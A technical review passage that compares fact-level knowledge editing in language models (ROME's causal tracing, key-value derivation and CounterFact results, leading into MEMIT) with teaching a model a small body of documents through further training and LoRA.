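# Learning new facts from a small set of documents versus editing single facts in a language model's weights

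## Two ways to put new knowledge into a model's weights

A language model's weights are numbers, usually billions of them, that are set during training and stay fixed while people use the model. Anything the model can answer without looking it up comes from the weights, so its knowledge stops at roughly the date of its last training text. Researchers have two main ways to add or correct knowledge by changing the weights after training. Knowledge editing changes the model's answer about one fact, ideally without changing anything else. Document learning trains the model further on a small body of text, such as a few textbooks or a company's internal papers, so that it can later answer questions about that text without seeing it.

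Suppose a company replaces its chief executive and publishes a five-page report on the change. A fact-editing method works with a triple of subject, relation and object, here (company, chief executive, name). The report contains the name too, but it also explains that the board dismissed the old chief executive after a failed acquisition and that the finance director will run the company until the successor starts in March. It adds that the successor's old division therefore needs a new head, and that a planned factory has to wait for the successor's review. Some of this would fit into more triples, such as (company, interim chief executive, finance director). The links between facts, expressed by "after", "until" and "therefore", are harder to represent because a triple has no slot for them.

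Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, make the same point with a real headline, in which supporters of Ukraine's incursion into Russian territory argue that it will give Kyiv leverage in peace talks. Most of that headline is some people's prediction about how one event will affect another. They also note other problems with news articles, which may not say who the main people are because regular readers already know, or may contradict earlier articles.

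### Inside the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Training on a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ means adjusting the weights to lower the loss

$$-\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

that is, to make each token that actually came next more probable. This is next-token prediction. Nothing in it marks some tokens as facts and others as style or grammar.

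Nearly all the models in this field are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the computation compactly. At layer $l$ and token position $i$, the model keeps a vector called the hidden state, and each layer adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}.$$

The term $a$ comes from attention, which draws information from the positions up to and including this one. The term $m$ comes from the MLP layer, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. It multiplies its input by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the model has to move information about the Space Needle from the early positions to the last one, where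 it predicts "Seattle". Many fact editors are based on a guess about which of these components supplies the city. Meng and colleagues' editor, ROME, changes a single MLP matrix.

Finetuning is further training of an already trained model, and it can change all of the model's weights unless the researcher freezes some. Continued pretraining is finetuning on plain text with the same next-token objective as the original pretraining. Developers have long used it with large amounts of text to specialise models in medicine, law or code. The projects listed in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) trained on between 14.9 billion and 620 billion tokens. The paper's own corpus had 1.3 million tokens, and a five-page report has a few thousand.

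Finetuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. LoRA freezes each original matrix $W$, trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and uses

$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a constant scaling factor. The rank is the number of columns in $B$ (and of rows in $A$). A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while at rank 16 the two thin matrices together hold about 131,000. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the method in *LoRA* (2021), reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full finetuning of GPT-3.

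Whether such a small change can hold new facts depends mostly on the rank and on how much there is to learn. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA matched full finetuning on small and medium-sized datasets and fell behind once the data exceeded its capacity. Those datasets taught instruction following and reasoning, but the pattern for facts looks similar. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA modules on between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of made-up phone numbers or altered facts. Higher ranks stored more, and at any fixed rank recall fell as the amount of data grew. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested newer knowledge in the small model Gemma-3-1B and found that the lowest ranks did slightly worse than full continued pretraining, while higher ranks did as well or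 slightly better. A poor result from a low-rank LoRA is therefore weak evidence against training on documents in general.

### What each task asks for

An edit changes a triple $(s, r, o)$ to $(s, r, o^*)$, keeping the subject and relation but replacing the object. Meng and colleagues give the example of moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, and they judge an edit by three tests. Efficacy is whether the edit works on its own prompt. Generalisation is whether it also works on rewordings of that prompt. Specificity is whether other facts remain unchanged, and a stricter version of this test checks closely related facts, such as the locations of other buildings that really are in Seattle.

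Benchmarks differ in what they count as a successful edit. On CounterFact, a set of deliberately false edits compiled by Meng and colleagues, an edit counts as effective if it leaves the new object more probable than the original, $P(o^*) > P(o)$. An edit from Seattle to Paris passes if the model then gives Paris a probability of 2% and Seattle 1%, even if the model would write some other word. On the older zsRE benchmark, the new object has to be the model's top prediction.

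Other papers use other names for these tests. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) calls them reliability, generality and locality, where generality means that the edit still holds when the question is reworded. In *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), generality also covers any question whose answer logically depends on the edited fact, which is much harder to achieve. For example, after an edit changes a company's chief executive, "Who runs the company?" is a rewording, but "Which university did the company's chief executive attend?" requires the new name and a second fact about that person. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the facts that must change along with an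 edit its ripple effect, and test them separately. An editor can do very well on reworded questions and badly on these dependent facts.

For document learning, Yang and colleagues start from a source corpus $\mathcal{D}_{\text{source}}$ and a set of test questions $\mathcal{Q}_{\text{test}}$ about it. The model trains on the corpus, or on synthetic text that another model has generated from it, and then answers the questions closed-book, with no source text in the prompt. A question like "Where was he born?" is unclear without the passage it refers to, so Yang and colleagues put the title and author of the relevant article into each question. A question about the company report could ask why the board delayed the factory, which no single triple answers.

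A closed-book score means little without something to compare it with. Abonizio and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 117 recent news articles with four questions each. For comparison, they used two scores from the model before this training. Its closed-book score was the floor, and its score with the right article in the prompt was the ceiling.

The definition of document learning has no counterpart to specificity. Researchers who care about damage to the model add a test for it, usually a coarse one. Abonizio and colleagues, for example, averaged accuracy over seven general benchmarks of reasoning and reading. That average would fall if a model got worse at common sense, but it probably wouldn't reveal that the model now gives the new chief executive's name for a rival company, which is the kind of error that editing researchers look for first.

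Two methods that don't change the weights are baselines for both tasks. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection for relevant passages and places them in the prompt. In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt, often with worked examples of how to use it, and relies on the model to follow the prompt rather than the knowledge in its weights. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) classes in-context editing as "external" editing, separate from methods that alter the model.

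These are strong alternatives to changing the weights. When Abonizio and colleagues retrieved the single best-matching article by keyword search, the model scored almost as well as when they supplied the correct article by hand. Retrieving the five best 512-token chunks did much worse, and retrieval often lowered accuracy on the general benchmarks more than training did. The usual argument for writing knowledge into the weights is that prompts have limited room, long prompts take more compute, and retrieval can break up evidence that belongs together. The two approaches can also be combined. Yang and colleagues got better answers from RAG with a model that had already trained on synthetic text about the corpus than with the original model.

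### Unit, update and purpose

The contrast between the two tasks comes from a related-work paragraph in a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues, who distinguish their aim of learning a small corpus from learning "atomic, sentence-length facts". *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang's doctoral thesis (2026), repeats the distinction and adds that editing works for atomic facts but does not scale to the knowledge in a corpus. That may well be right, but the 2024 paper did not test it. Its experiments compared EntiGraph, which expands a small corpus into synthetic text, with training on the original documents and on paraphrases of them, not with fact editors.

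The contrast also combines three differences that can vary separately. The first is the unit of knowledge, which may be a triple or a document. The second is the update, which may be a local change to selected weights or unrestricted training in which any weight may change. (LoRA doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it limits the rank of the change but not its location.) The third is the purpose, which may be to replace something the model has already learned or to add something that was not in its training data. Much work falls between ROME and EntiGraph, which look like natural opposites because they differ in all three ways.

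| Work | Unit | Update | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues (ROME) | Triple | One MLP matrix | Replace |
| Yang and colleagues | Documents | All weights | Add |
| Back and colleagues, altered facts | Triple | LoRA | Replace |
| Back and colleagues, research papers | Documents | LoRA | Add |

Editing methods have been moving towards longer text for some time. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes some methods that split a passage into triples and edit those, and others that edit the passage directly. One of the editing methods reviewed in *ManiEdit* (2026) is ordinary finetuning with a better training recipe, so "editing" there refers to a goal more than a technique. Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use the word even more loosely in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*. They train a model to reason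 over edited facts, then use retrieval to fetch the facts themselves.

An experiment can vary one of these differences while holding another fixed. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) applied the same local update to single facts and to passages from documents. They replaced one MLP layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a table of a million memory slots. For each batch of new text, they trained only the slots that the model used heavily for that text and rarely for ordinary pretraining text. They taught the model 1,000 single facts in sequence and, in a separate run, 1,824 paragraph-sized chunks of Wikipedia.

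After training on the single facts, the score on an unrelated set of questions dropped by 11% with the local update, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full finetuning. On the Wikipedia chunks, LoRA and full finetuning learned as much as the local update but again forgot more. So a local update can protect old knowledge whether the new material is a sentence or a document, at least in a model built with such a table, which most models lack.

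Purpose is the easiest of the three to overlook. Cohen and colleagues distinguish modifying a fact that the model already encodes from injecting one that it lacks, and the same request can do either, depending on the model's existing knowledge. *MMKU-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, also treats updating and injecting as separate tasks. Whether a new fact should replace an old one depends on the relation. A company normally has one chief executive, so a new name should replace the old one, but a person can have several siblings, so adding one should leave the others in place.

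To measure how much this matters, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, trained GPT-2 models on 2,000 facts, then on 1,000 more, and tested them on the first 2,000. When the later facts were new, the smallest model still got about 93% of the old ones right after ordinary finetuning, and over 98% when the update was confined to neurons that earlier training had used little. They then trained the model on facts that contradicted some of what it had just learned. Accuracy on the original 2,000, which were unrelated to the contradiction, fell below 60% even when only 10 to 100 facts changed, and confining the update to little-used neurons did not prevent this. Larger models, up to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, showed the same pattern. These are old models trained on short, templated sentences, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems or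 to real documents.

One name in the company's report contradicts what the model has learned, and nearly everything else in the report is new. Benchmarks usually favor either contradictory or new information. CounterFact consists of false statements chosen to conflict with what the model has learned, while researchers who study document learning look for text that was not in the model's training data. If an editing method damages a model more than document training does, part of the difference may therefore come from the contradictions rather than the method.

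## Finding where a fact is recalled

ROME changes one MLP matrix. Meng and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 48 layers and an MLP in each. They developed causal tracing to choose which MLP to edit. They damage the information the model receives about a subject, then restore internal states to find which ones bring back the correct answer.

### Causal tracing

A trace runs the model three times on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, they leave the rest of the prompt unchanged but add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. In the third run, they add the same kind of noise, then restore the hidden state from the clean run at one layer and one token position and let the model compute the rest.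 If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information about the Space Needle that the answer depends on.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the corrupted run, and $P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ its probability when the state at layer $l$ and position $i$ is restored. The total effect (TE) is the probability lost to the noise, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much of it one restored state wins back:

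$$\text{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o].$$

Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and they reported an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring states helped most in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, because the model computes its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers, which they call the early site. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss.

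Meng and colleagues separated the roles of MLP layers and attention by restoring only MLP outputs or only attention outputs. Restoring a single layer's output made almost no difference, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at once. The MLP effect at the last subject token peaked at 6.6 points, against 1.6 for attention. Attention had the larger effect at the end of the prompt.

They also restored a hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept it. It seems that the low states help only because MLP layers above them process the subject further, and that this processing is finished by the upper layers. Holding the attention outputs to their corrupted values instead produced no such change.

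From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject and output properties the model has memorised about it. They proposed that these outputs add up over several layers and that attention in higher layers copies the sum to the last token. They also conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. ROME relies on something like this conjecture, since restoring a single MLP layer's output had almost no effect.

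*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used different tests and reached a similar account, in which MLP layers enrich the subject's representation and attention layers extract the property. But it gives attention a larger role, because attention layers often encode links between subjects and properties in their own weights.

Individual traces can differ a lot from the average. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", not the last word. The model's answer about where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mainly on "Madame", so it looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her.

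### Does a trace show where to edit?

If facts are stored at the early site, edits should work best there. Meng and colleagues tested this by running ROME at different layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where generalisation and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, and the strongest window of MLP layers in the traces was centred on layer 17.

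This comparison uses averages. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) examines whether it also holds for individual facts. The researchers traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Edits to GPT-J are usually made somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then edited each fact separately at each of nine layers and measured how much the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing is a guide to editing, a fact should be easier to change at the layers where its trace is strong.

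It wasn't. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. They also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in edit success the choice of layer could explain, and how much the tracing effect added:

| Edit and outcome | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, original prompt | 94.7% | 94.8% |
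| ROME, reworded prompts | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Finetuning five layers to give the true answer despite noise | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The top row is weaker evidence against tracing than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance is probably the gap between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain. On reworded prompts, much more variance was left to explain, and tracing still added only 2.4 points.

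The bottom row comes from tests on tasks that might suit tracing better. Hase and colleagues thought a trace might be more useful for erasing or strengthening a fact than for replacing it. They also trained the model to give the true answer when the subject is noisy, which is nearly the same task as tracing. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, tracing added at most 3.2 points to what the layer explained, and at most 1.5 outside the noisy-subject task. The results were about the same for GPT-2 XL, and for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

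### How an edit can work somewhere else

Hase and colleagues' suggested explanation is that an edit can override a fact without removing it. If layers 16 to 20 normally add vectors that favour "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 can add a vector that favours "Paris" so strongly that "Paris" still wins after the later layers have made their contributions. ROME is well suited to this because it chooses the new vector by its effect on the model's final answer, with all the later layers in place. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

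In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) applied GPT-2 XL's output matrix to the hidden state after each layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. For "Elon Musk was born in", the first hint of South Africa came at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top prediction at layer 24. If the edit had revised the old fact in place, one would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. This single case in an old model illustrates an edit overriding a fact but can't show how common that is.

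Hase and colleagues themselves raise a difficulty with this account. Later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers around badly damages a transformer, so it is odd that a fact can enter at so many depths. They cite a 2021 study of the model BERT by Zhao, Pascual and colleagues as evidence of the damage. But Meng and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that reordering layers changes little, and base their conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable partly on it.

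The experiment refutes the rule that one should edit a fact at the layer where its own trace peaks, but the traces may still be accurate as a description of recall. Tracing measures which states carry information about the subject while the model answers, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights can best alter the answer. Hase and colleagues also accept that the last subject token is, on average, the best position for ROME, though they note that a fact-by-fact test would be stronger evidence.

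The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Middle layers at the last subject token are good places to edit most facts, including facts whose traces peak elsewhere, and averaging over facts hides this mismatch between where traces peak and where edits work. The conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact predicts part of this, since it gives the layer that happens to hold a fact no special advantage. But it also weakens the inference from where a fact can be edited to where it is stored, because if a fact can be written in many places, a successful edit in one of them is little evidence of where the fact was originally.

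Wang and Veitch (2025) make that argument more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They worked out the best possible edit at a given location for changing a model's behaviour, and found an example where the best edits at random locations did as well as retraining the full model.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues, in reply to Hase and colleagues, that the method of localisation matters, at least for making edits robust. Some methods pick out components that turn knowledge already present in the hidden state into the required output format. After an edit to those components, a question in another format may still bring out the old fact. Finetuning the components where the knowledge first enters the hidden state gave more robust edits. Both findings can be right, because Hase and colleagues scored edits on the original prompt and on rewordings of it.

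Researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026) traces six models and in each one edits the six adjacent layers with the largest combined indirect effect. This may well find a good region, but editing different layers in turn and comparing the results would test the choice more directly.

### Other models and other routes

The early site also appears in models other than GPT-2. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, found it in a recurrent model that has neither attention nor MLP layers. They replaced the subject with another, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, instead of adding noise, which can push a model into states that never occur in normal use. The model had the same early and late sites, and ROME worked over a wide range of its early and middle layers. In transformers, MLP layers are active only at the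 early site, but no single component of Mamba was. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports both sites in four models, including some that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right.

The role of MLP layers is less uniform across models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) traced 100 facts in each of 17 transformers. The GPT models and most LLaMA models followed the familiar pattern, but in Qwen models restoring early attention outputs had a large effect. Further tests gave conflicting results. Blocking the attention layer with the most concentrated effect in Qwen-2.5-1.5B reduced the indirect effect by only 8%, while blocking the corresponding MLP layer reduced it by 84%. Early attention mattered again when they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero. Choe and colleagues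 think that information can get around one blocked attention layer, and conclude that Qwen recalls facts mainly through attention. That may be right, but the 84% reduction suggests that its MLP layers also play a large part.

Even within one model, the layer to which a fact is traced depends on the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16, 12 or 20 of GPT-2 XL with three different prompts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) argues that models store facts in ways partly specific to the format of the task. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found several sets of layers that could each produce the same fact, often with gaps between the layers. It leaves open whether a model normally uses more than one of these sets or does so only when an experimenter forces it to. If it normally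 uses several, an edit could change the answer produced by one set and leave the old fact available through another. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) prefer an editor that changes several layers to ROME because facts seem to be spread over more than one layer.

### Other kinds of learning

All of this concerns triples, but a document can also teach new words, causes and procedures. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested whether these are best learned in the same layers. They trained LoRA modules on Llama-3.1-8B, either in all 32 layers or in only eight early, middle or late layers. The synthetic training material covered five kinds of learning, with 25 items for each.

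One of the invented facts was that the capital of Norvessa is Lumo. Acquisition is accuracy on direct and reworded questions about such facts. Transfer is accuracy on less direct uses, such as "Which city is Norvessa governed from?", and boundedness is accuracy on questions where the new answer would be wrong, such as "Is Norvessa's capital Merin?" The scores for facts were:

| Layers trained | Acquisition | Transfer | Boundedness |
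|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 32.4% | 20.4% | 37.6% |
| Middle | 38.0% | 35.3% | 46.9% |
| Late | 52.1% | 63.1% | 57.1% |
| All | 89.6% | 82.0% | 33.3% |

The best region to train was different for other kinds of material. Of the three regions, the early layers were best for learning that "daxel" means bird, with 97.2% acquisition against 76.3% for the late layers, but using the word in new ways required training the whole model. The middle layers gave the best transfer for causal rules and multi-step procedures. For rules of behaviour, such as asking for a missing email recipient, the late layers were best for learning the action and the middle layers for learning when not to take it.

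The pattern for facts doesn't extend to learning in general, and it doesn't match ROME's pattern either. ROME's default layer in GPT-J is about a fifth of the way up, near the region where LoRA learned facts worst. The methods differ in purpose, since ROME overwrites a known fact at one token, while these LoRA modules learned invented facts from ordinary training examples. Still, this is another case where the layers that recall a fact are a poor guide to which layers to train on new ones.

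Ramnauth and Scassellati found that late layers did better than early ones on transfer of facts in all five model families they tested. Late layers were still the best region for facts when every condition had about the same number of trainable parameters. But the choice of model explained 34.2% of the variation in the profiles, and the kind of learning explained 25.0%.

Training all the layers, the method closest to ordinary document training, taught the model the most facts and led it to generalize them furthest. It also produced the lowest boundedness score, meaning the model often applied what it had learned where it shouldn't have. Before training, the model scored 99.3% on the boundedness questions, largely because it had no new facts to misapply.

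## Rewriting a fact in the weights

After choosing a layer, an editing method has to change that layer's weights so that one subject produces a new object and other facts stay the same. ROME does this for one fact in one layer. Two later methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, extend the same algebra to thousands of facts. All three are locate-then-edit methods, which change only the layers where a fact is thought to be recalled. In those layers, all three change the second matrix of the MLP, written $W$ below.

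### Keys and values

The matrix $W$ takes in a vector $k$ and returns $Wk$, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Meng and colleagues treat this multiplication as a lookup in a memory. The input is a key that identifies a subject, and the output is a value that holds what the model recalls about it. These keys and values are unrelated to the ones in attention layers. If the columns of $K$ are all the keys in use and the columns of $V$ are the matching values, then $W$ is a good memory when $WK \approx V$.

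Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 dimensions, so the matrix can freely set the values of at most 6,400 independent keys. The model handles far more subjects than that, so adding a new key-value pair will almost always disturb some old ones. ROME is designed to keep the disturbance small, but it first needs a key and a value for the new fact.

To get the key $k_*$ for the Space Needle, ROME runs the model on short texts, each made of a few random words followed by "Space Needle". It takes the vector entering $W$ at the subject's last token and averages it over the texts, so that the key doesn't depend too much on one context. When Meng and colleagues left out the random words, ROME's overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

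The model reads from left to right, so words after the subject can't affect this vector. "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" therefore produce the same key. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo et al., 2026) also found that a subject's keys in Llama 3 are very similar across different prompt templates. The key identifies the subject but not the relation, so the new value has to encode both the relation and the new object.

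ROME finds that value, $v_*$, without touching the weights. It overwrites the MLP's output at the subject's last token with a trial vector $z$, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{z}(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{z}(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, $p$ is the edit prompt, $x_j$ is a random prefix and $o^*$ is the new object. The first term makes the new object probable. The second penalises any change in the model's predictions on the prompt $p'$, "Space Needle is a", so that the model still predicts that the Space Needle is a tower after the edit places it in Paris.

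The second term doesn't always work. After an edit to make Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL generated text in which Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this kind of error essence drift.

The search runs for at most 20 steps and stops early if the loss reaches 0.05, at which point the new object has an average probability of at least 95%. By comparison, GPT-2 XL assigned an average probability of only 27% to true facts it had already learned. Edited facts therefore get much higher probabilities than ordinary ones, which makes edits easier to detect.

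### Solving for the update

ROME now needs a new matrix $W'$ with $W'k_* = v_*$. Many matrices satisfy this, and ROME picks the one that best keeps the old pairs:

$$\text{minimise } \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad W'k_* = v_*.$$

Assume that the original $W$ is the best least-squares fit to the stored pairs. Then the derivative of the squared error is zero at $W$, which gives

$$WKK^\top = VK^\top.$$

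The constrained problem needs a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\|W'K - V\|^2 - \Lambda^\top(W'k_* - v_*)$ to zero gives

$$W'KK^\top = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$, leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric,

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top.$$

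Putting this into the constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ fixes the multiplier:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The stored values $V$ have cancelled out, so ROME requires the keys the model uses but not the values they return. The assumption that $W$ is a perfect fit is also fairly harmless, because one can define the stored values as whatever $W$ returns now.

The update is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, like a rank-1 LoRA module on a single matrix, but it comes from a formula instead of training. The matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10.2 million entries, and the 8,000 numbers in the two vectors determine how all of them change. An edit takes about two seconds on one graphics card, presumably spent mostly on the search for $v_*$.

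### What the covariance protects

$C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys, up to a constant factor that doesn't affect ROME. It measures how large the keys tend to be along each direction. The keys stored in pretraining are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, including commas and articles as well as names. The estimate therefore reflects the directions common in ordinary text and doesn't identify particular facts to preserve.

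If an update changes $W$ by $\Delta$, the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys is $\sum_i \|\Delta k_i\|^2$, which equals the trace of $\Delta C \Delta^\top$. ROME's update minimizes this total among all updates that send $k_*$ to $v_*$. *ManiEdit* proves a related result for its own editor: the change along each principal direction of $C$ is proportional to the edited key's component in that direction, divided by how large the other keys' components in that direction are. The same is true of ROME's formula.

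A case with two dimensions makes this easier to see. Suppose the memory holds four copies of the key $(1, 0)$ and one copy of $(0, 1)$, so that $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$, and suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The edit concerns the key $k_* = (1, 1)$, which should return $v_* = (3, 1)$. Then

$$C^{-1}k_* = (0.25,\ 1), \qquad (C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_* = 1.25, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{(2,\ 0)}{1.25} = (1.6,\ 0),$$

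and the update is

$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new key uses both directions equally, but the rarely used one takes four times as much of the change. If $C$ were the identity matrix, meaning that the editor treated both directions alike, the update would be $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$. Both updates give the edited key exactly the right output, and they differ in what they do to the other keys:

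| | $C = \text{diag}(4, 1)$ | $C$ = identity |
|---|---|---|
| Output for the edited key $(1, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ |
| Output for the common key $(1, 0)$ | $(1.4, 0)$ | $(2, 0)$ |
| Output for the rare key $(0, 1)$ | $(1.6, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Total squared change over the five stored keys | 3.2 | 5 |

Using $C$ lowers the total damage but moves more of it onto the rare key. This gives the least protection to knowledge the model rarely uses, which may include much of its knowledge about obscure subjects.

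The smallest possible total is $\|v_* - Wk_*\|^2 / (k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*)$, which here is $4/1.25 = 3.2$. It is smaller for a subject whose key points in an uncommon direction than for one whose key resembles the other keys.

### ROME on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact partly because the older zsRE benchmark barely detected side effects. zsRE checks each edit against one random unrelated fact, and every editing method they tried on GPT-2 XL left that score within a point of its starting value. CounterFact instead tests neighbouring subjects, for which the original answer is still correct. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to insert, two rewordings and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects.

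These are some of their 2022 results for single edits to GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019:

| | Efficacy | Rewordings | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Plain finetuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Finetuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The unedited model scored only 78.1 on neighbours, so ROME's 75.4 is a loss of less than three points. Plain finetuning made the model give the new object for many neighbours too. Limiting the weight changes mostly prevented this but made the edit fail on about half of the rewordings. ROME was the only editor compared that did well on both neighbours and rewordings.

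"Finetuning" here means training one MLP matrix on a single sentence until the loss falls to 0.03. Someone teaching a model a set of documents would use far more varied text and normally train many layers. The score of 40.4 is good evidence that training hard on one sentence damages the model's recall of nearby facts, but we can infer little from it about learning from documents.

The first two columns count prompts on which the new object is more probable than the old one, and the neighbour column counts those on which the old object is still more probable. Meng and colleagues report the size of the difference separately. After a ROME edit, the new object's probability was 97.9 percentage points higher than the old one's on the edit prompt but 62.7 points higher on rewordings, so the edit was quite a bit weaker on rewordings than the scores of 100.0 and 96.4 suggest.

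Because the three tests compare two words, a broken model that could no longer tell the two objects apart would score about 50 on all of them. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, used ROME to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J one after another, and it scored 50.2, 50.4 and 50.2. These scores are about what random guessing would give, so they don't indicate partial success. Finetuning on the same 10,000 facts scored 99.4 on efficacy, but the model's text was so repetitive that the researchers called it a complete generation failure.

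CounterFact does include measures of how repetitive the generated text is and how similar it is to articles about subjects that really have the new property. Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare text from models edited with ROME and models edited with the limited form of finetuning, using 50 facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact as they were to rate the finetuned models' text that way. But they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference that the automatic measure of repetitiveness had not detected.

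The three main scores also don't measure whether the model changes the other facts that would be different if the edit were true. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. This claim is consistent with the edit but doesn't follow from it. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will guess plausible new facts that are likely to be false.

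### MEMIT: many facts over several layers

ROME's constraint applies to one key, and making thousands of edits one at a time soon damages the model. MEMIT, the method introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles a whole batch together. It drops the exact constraint and minimises the squared error on old and new pairs combined. If $K_1$ holds the keys of the new facts and $M_1$ their target values, the same least-squares algebra gives

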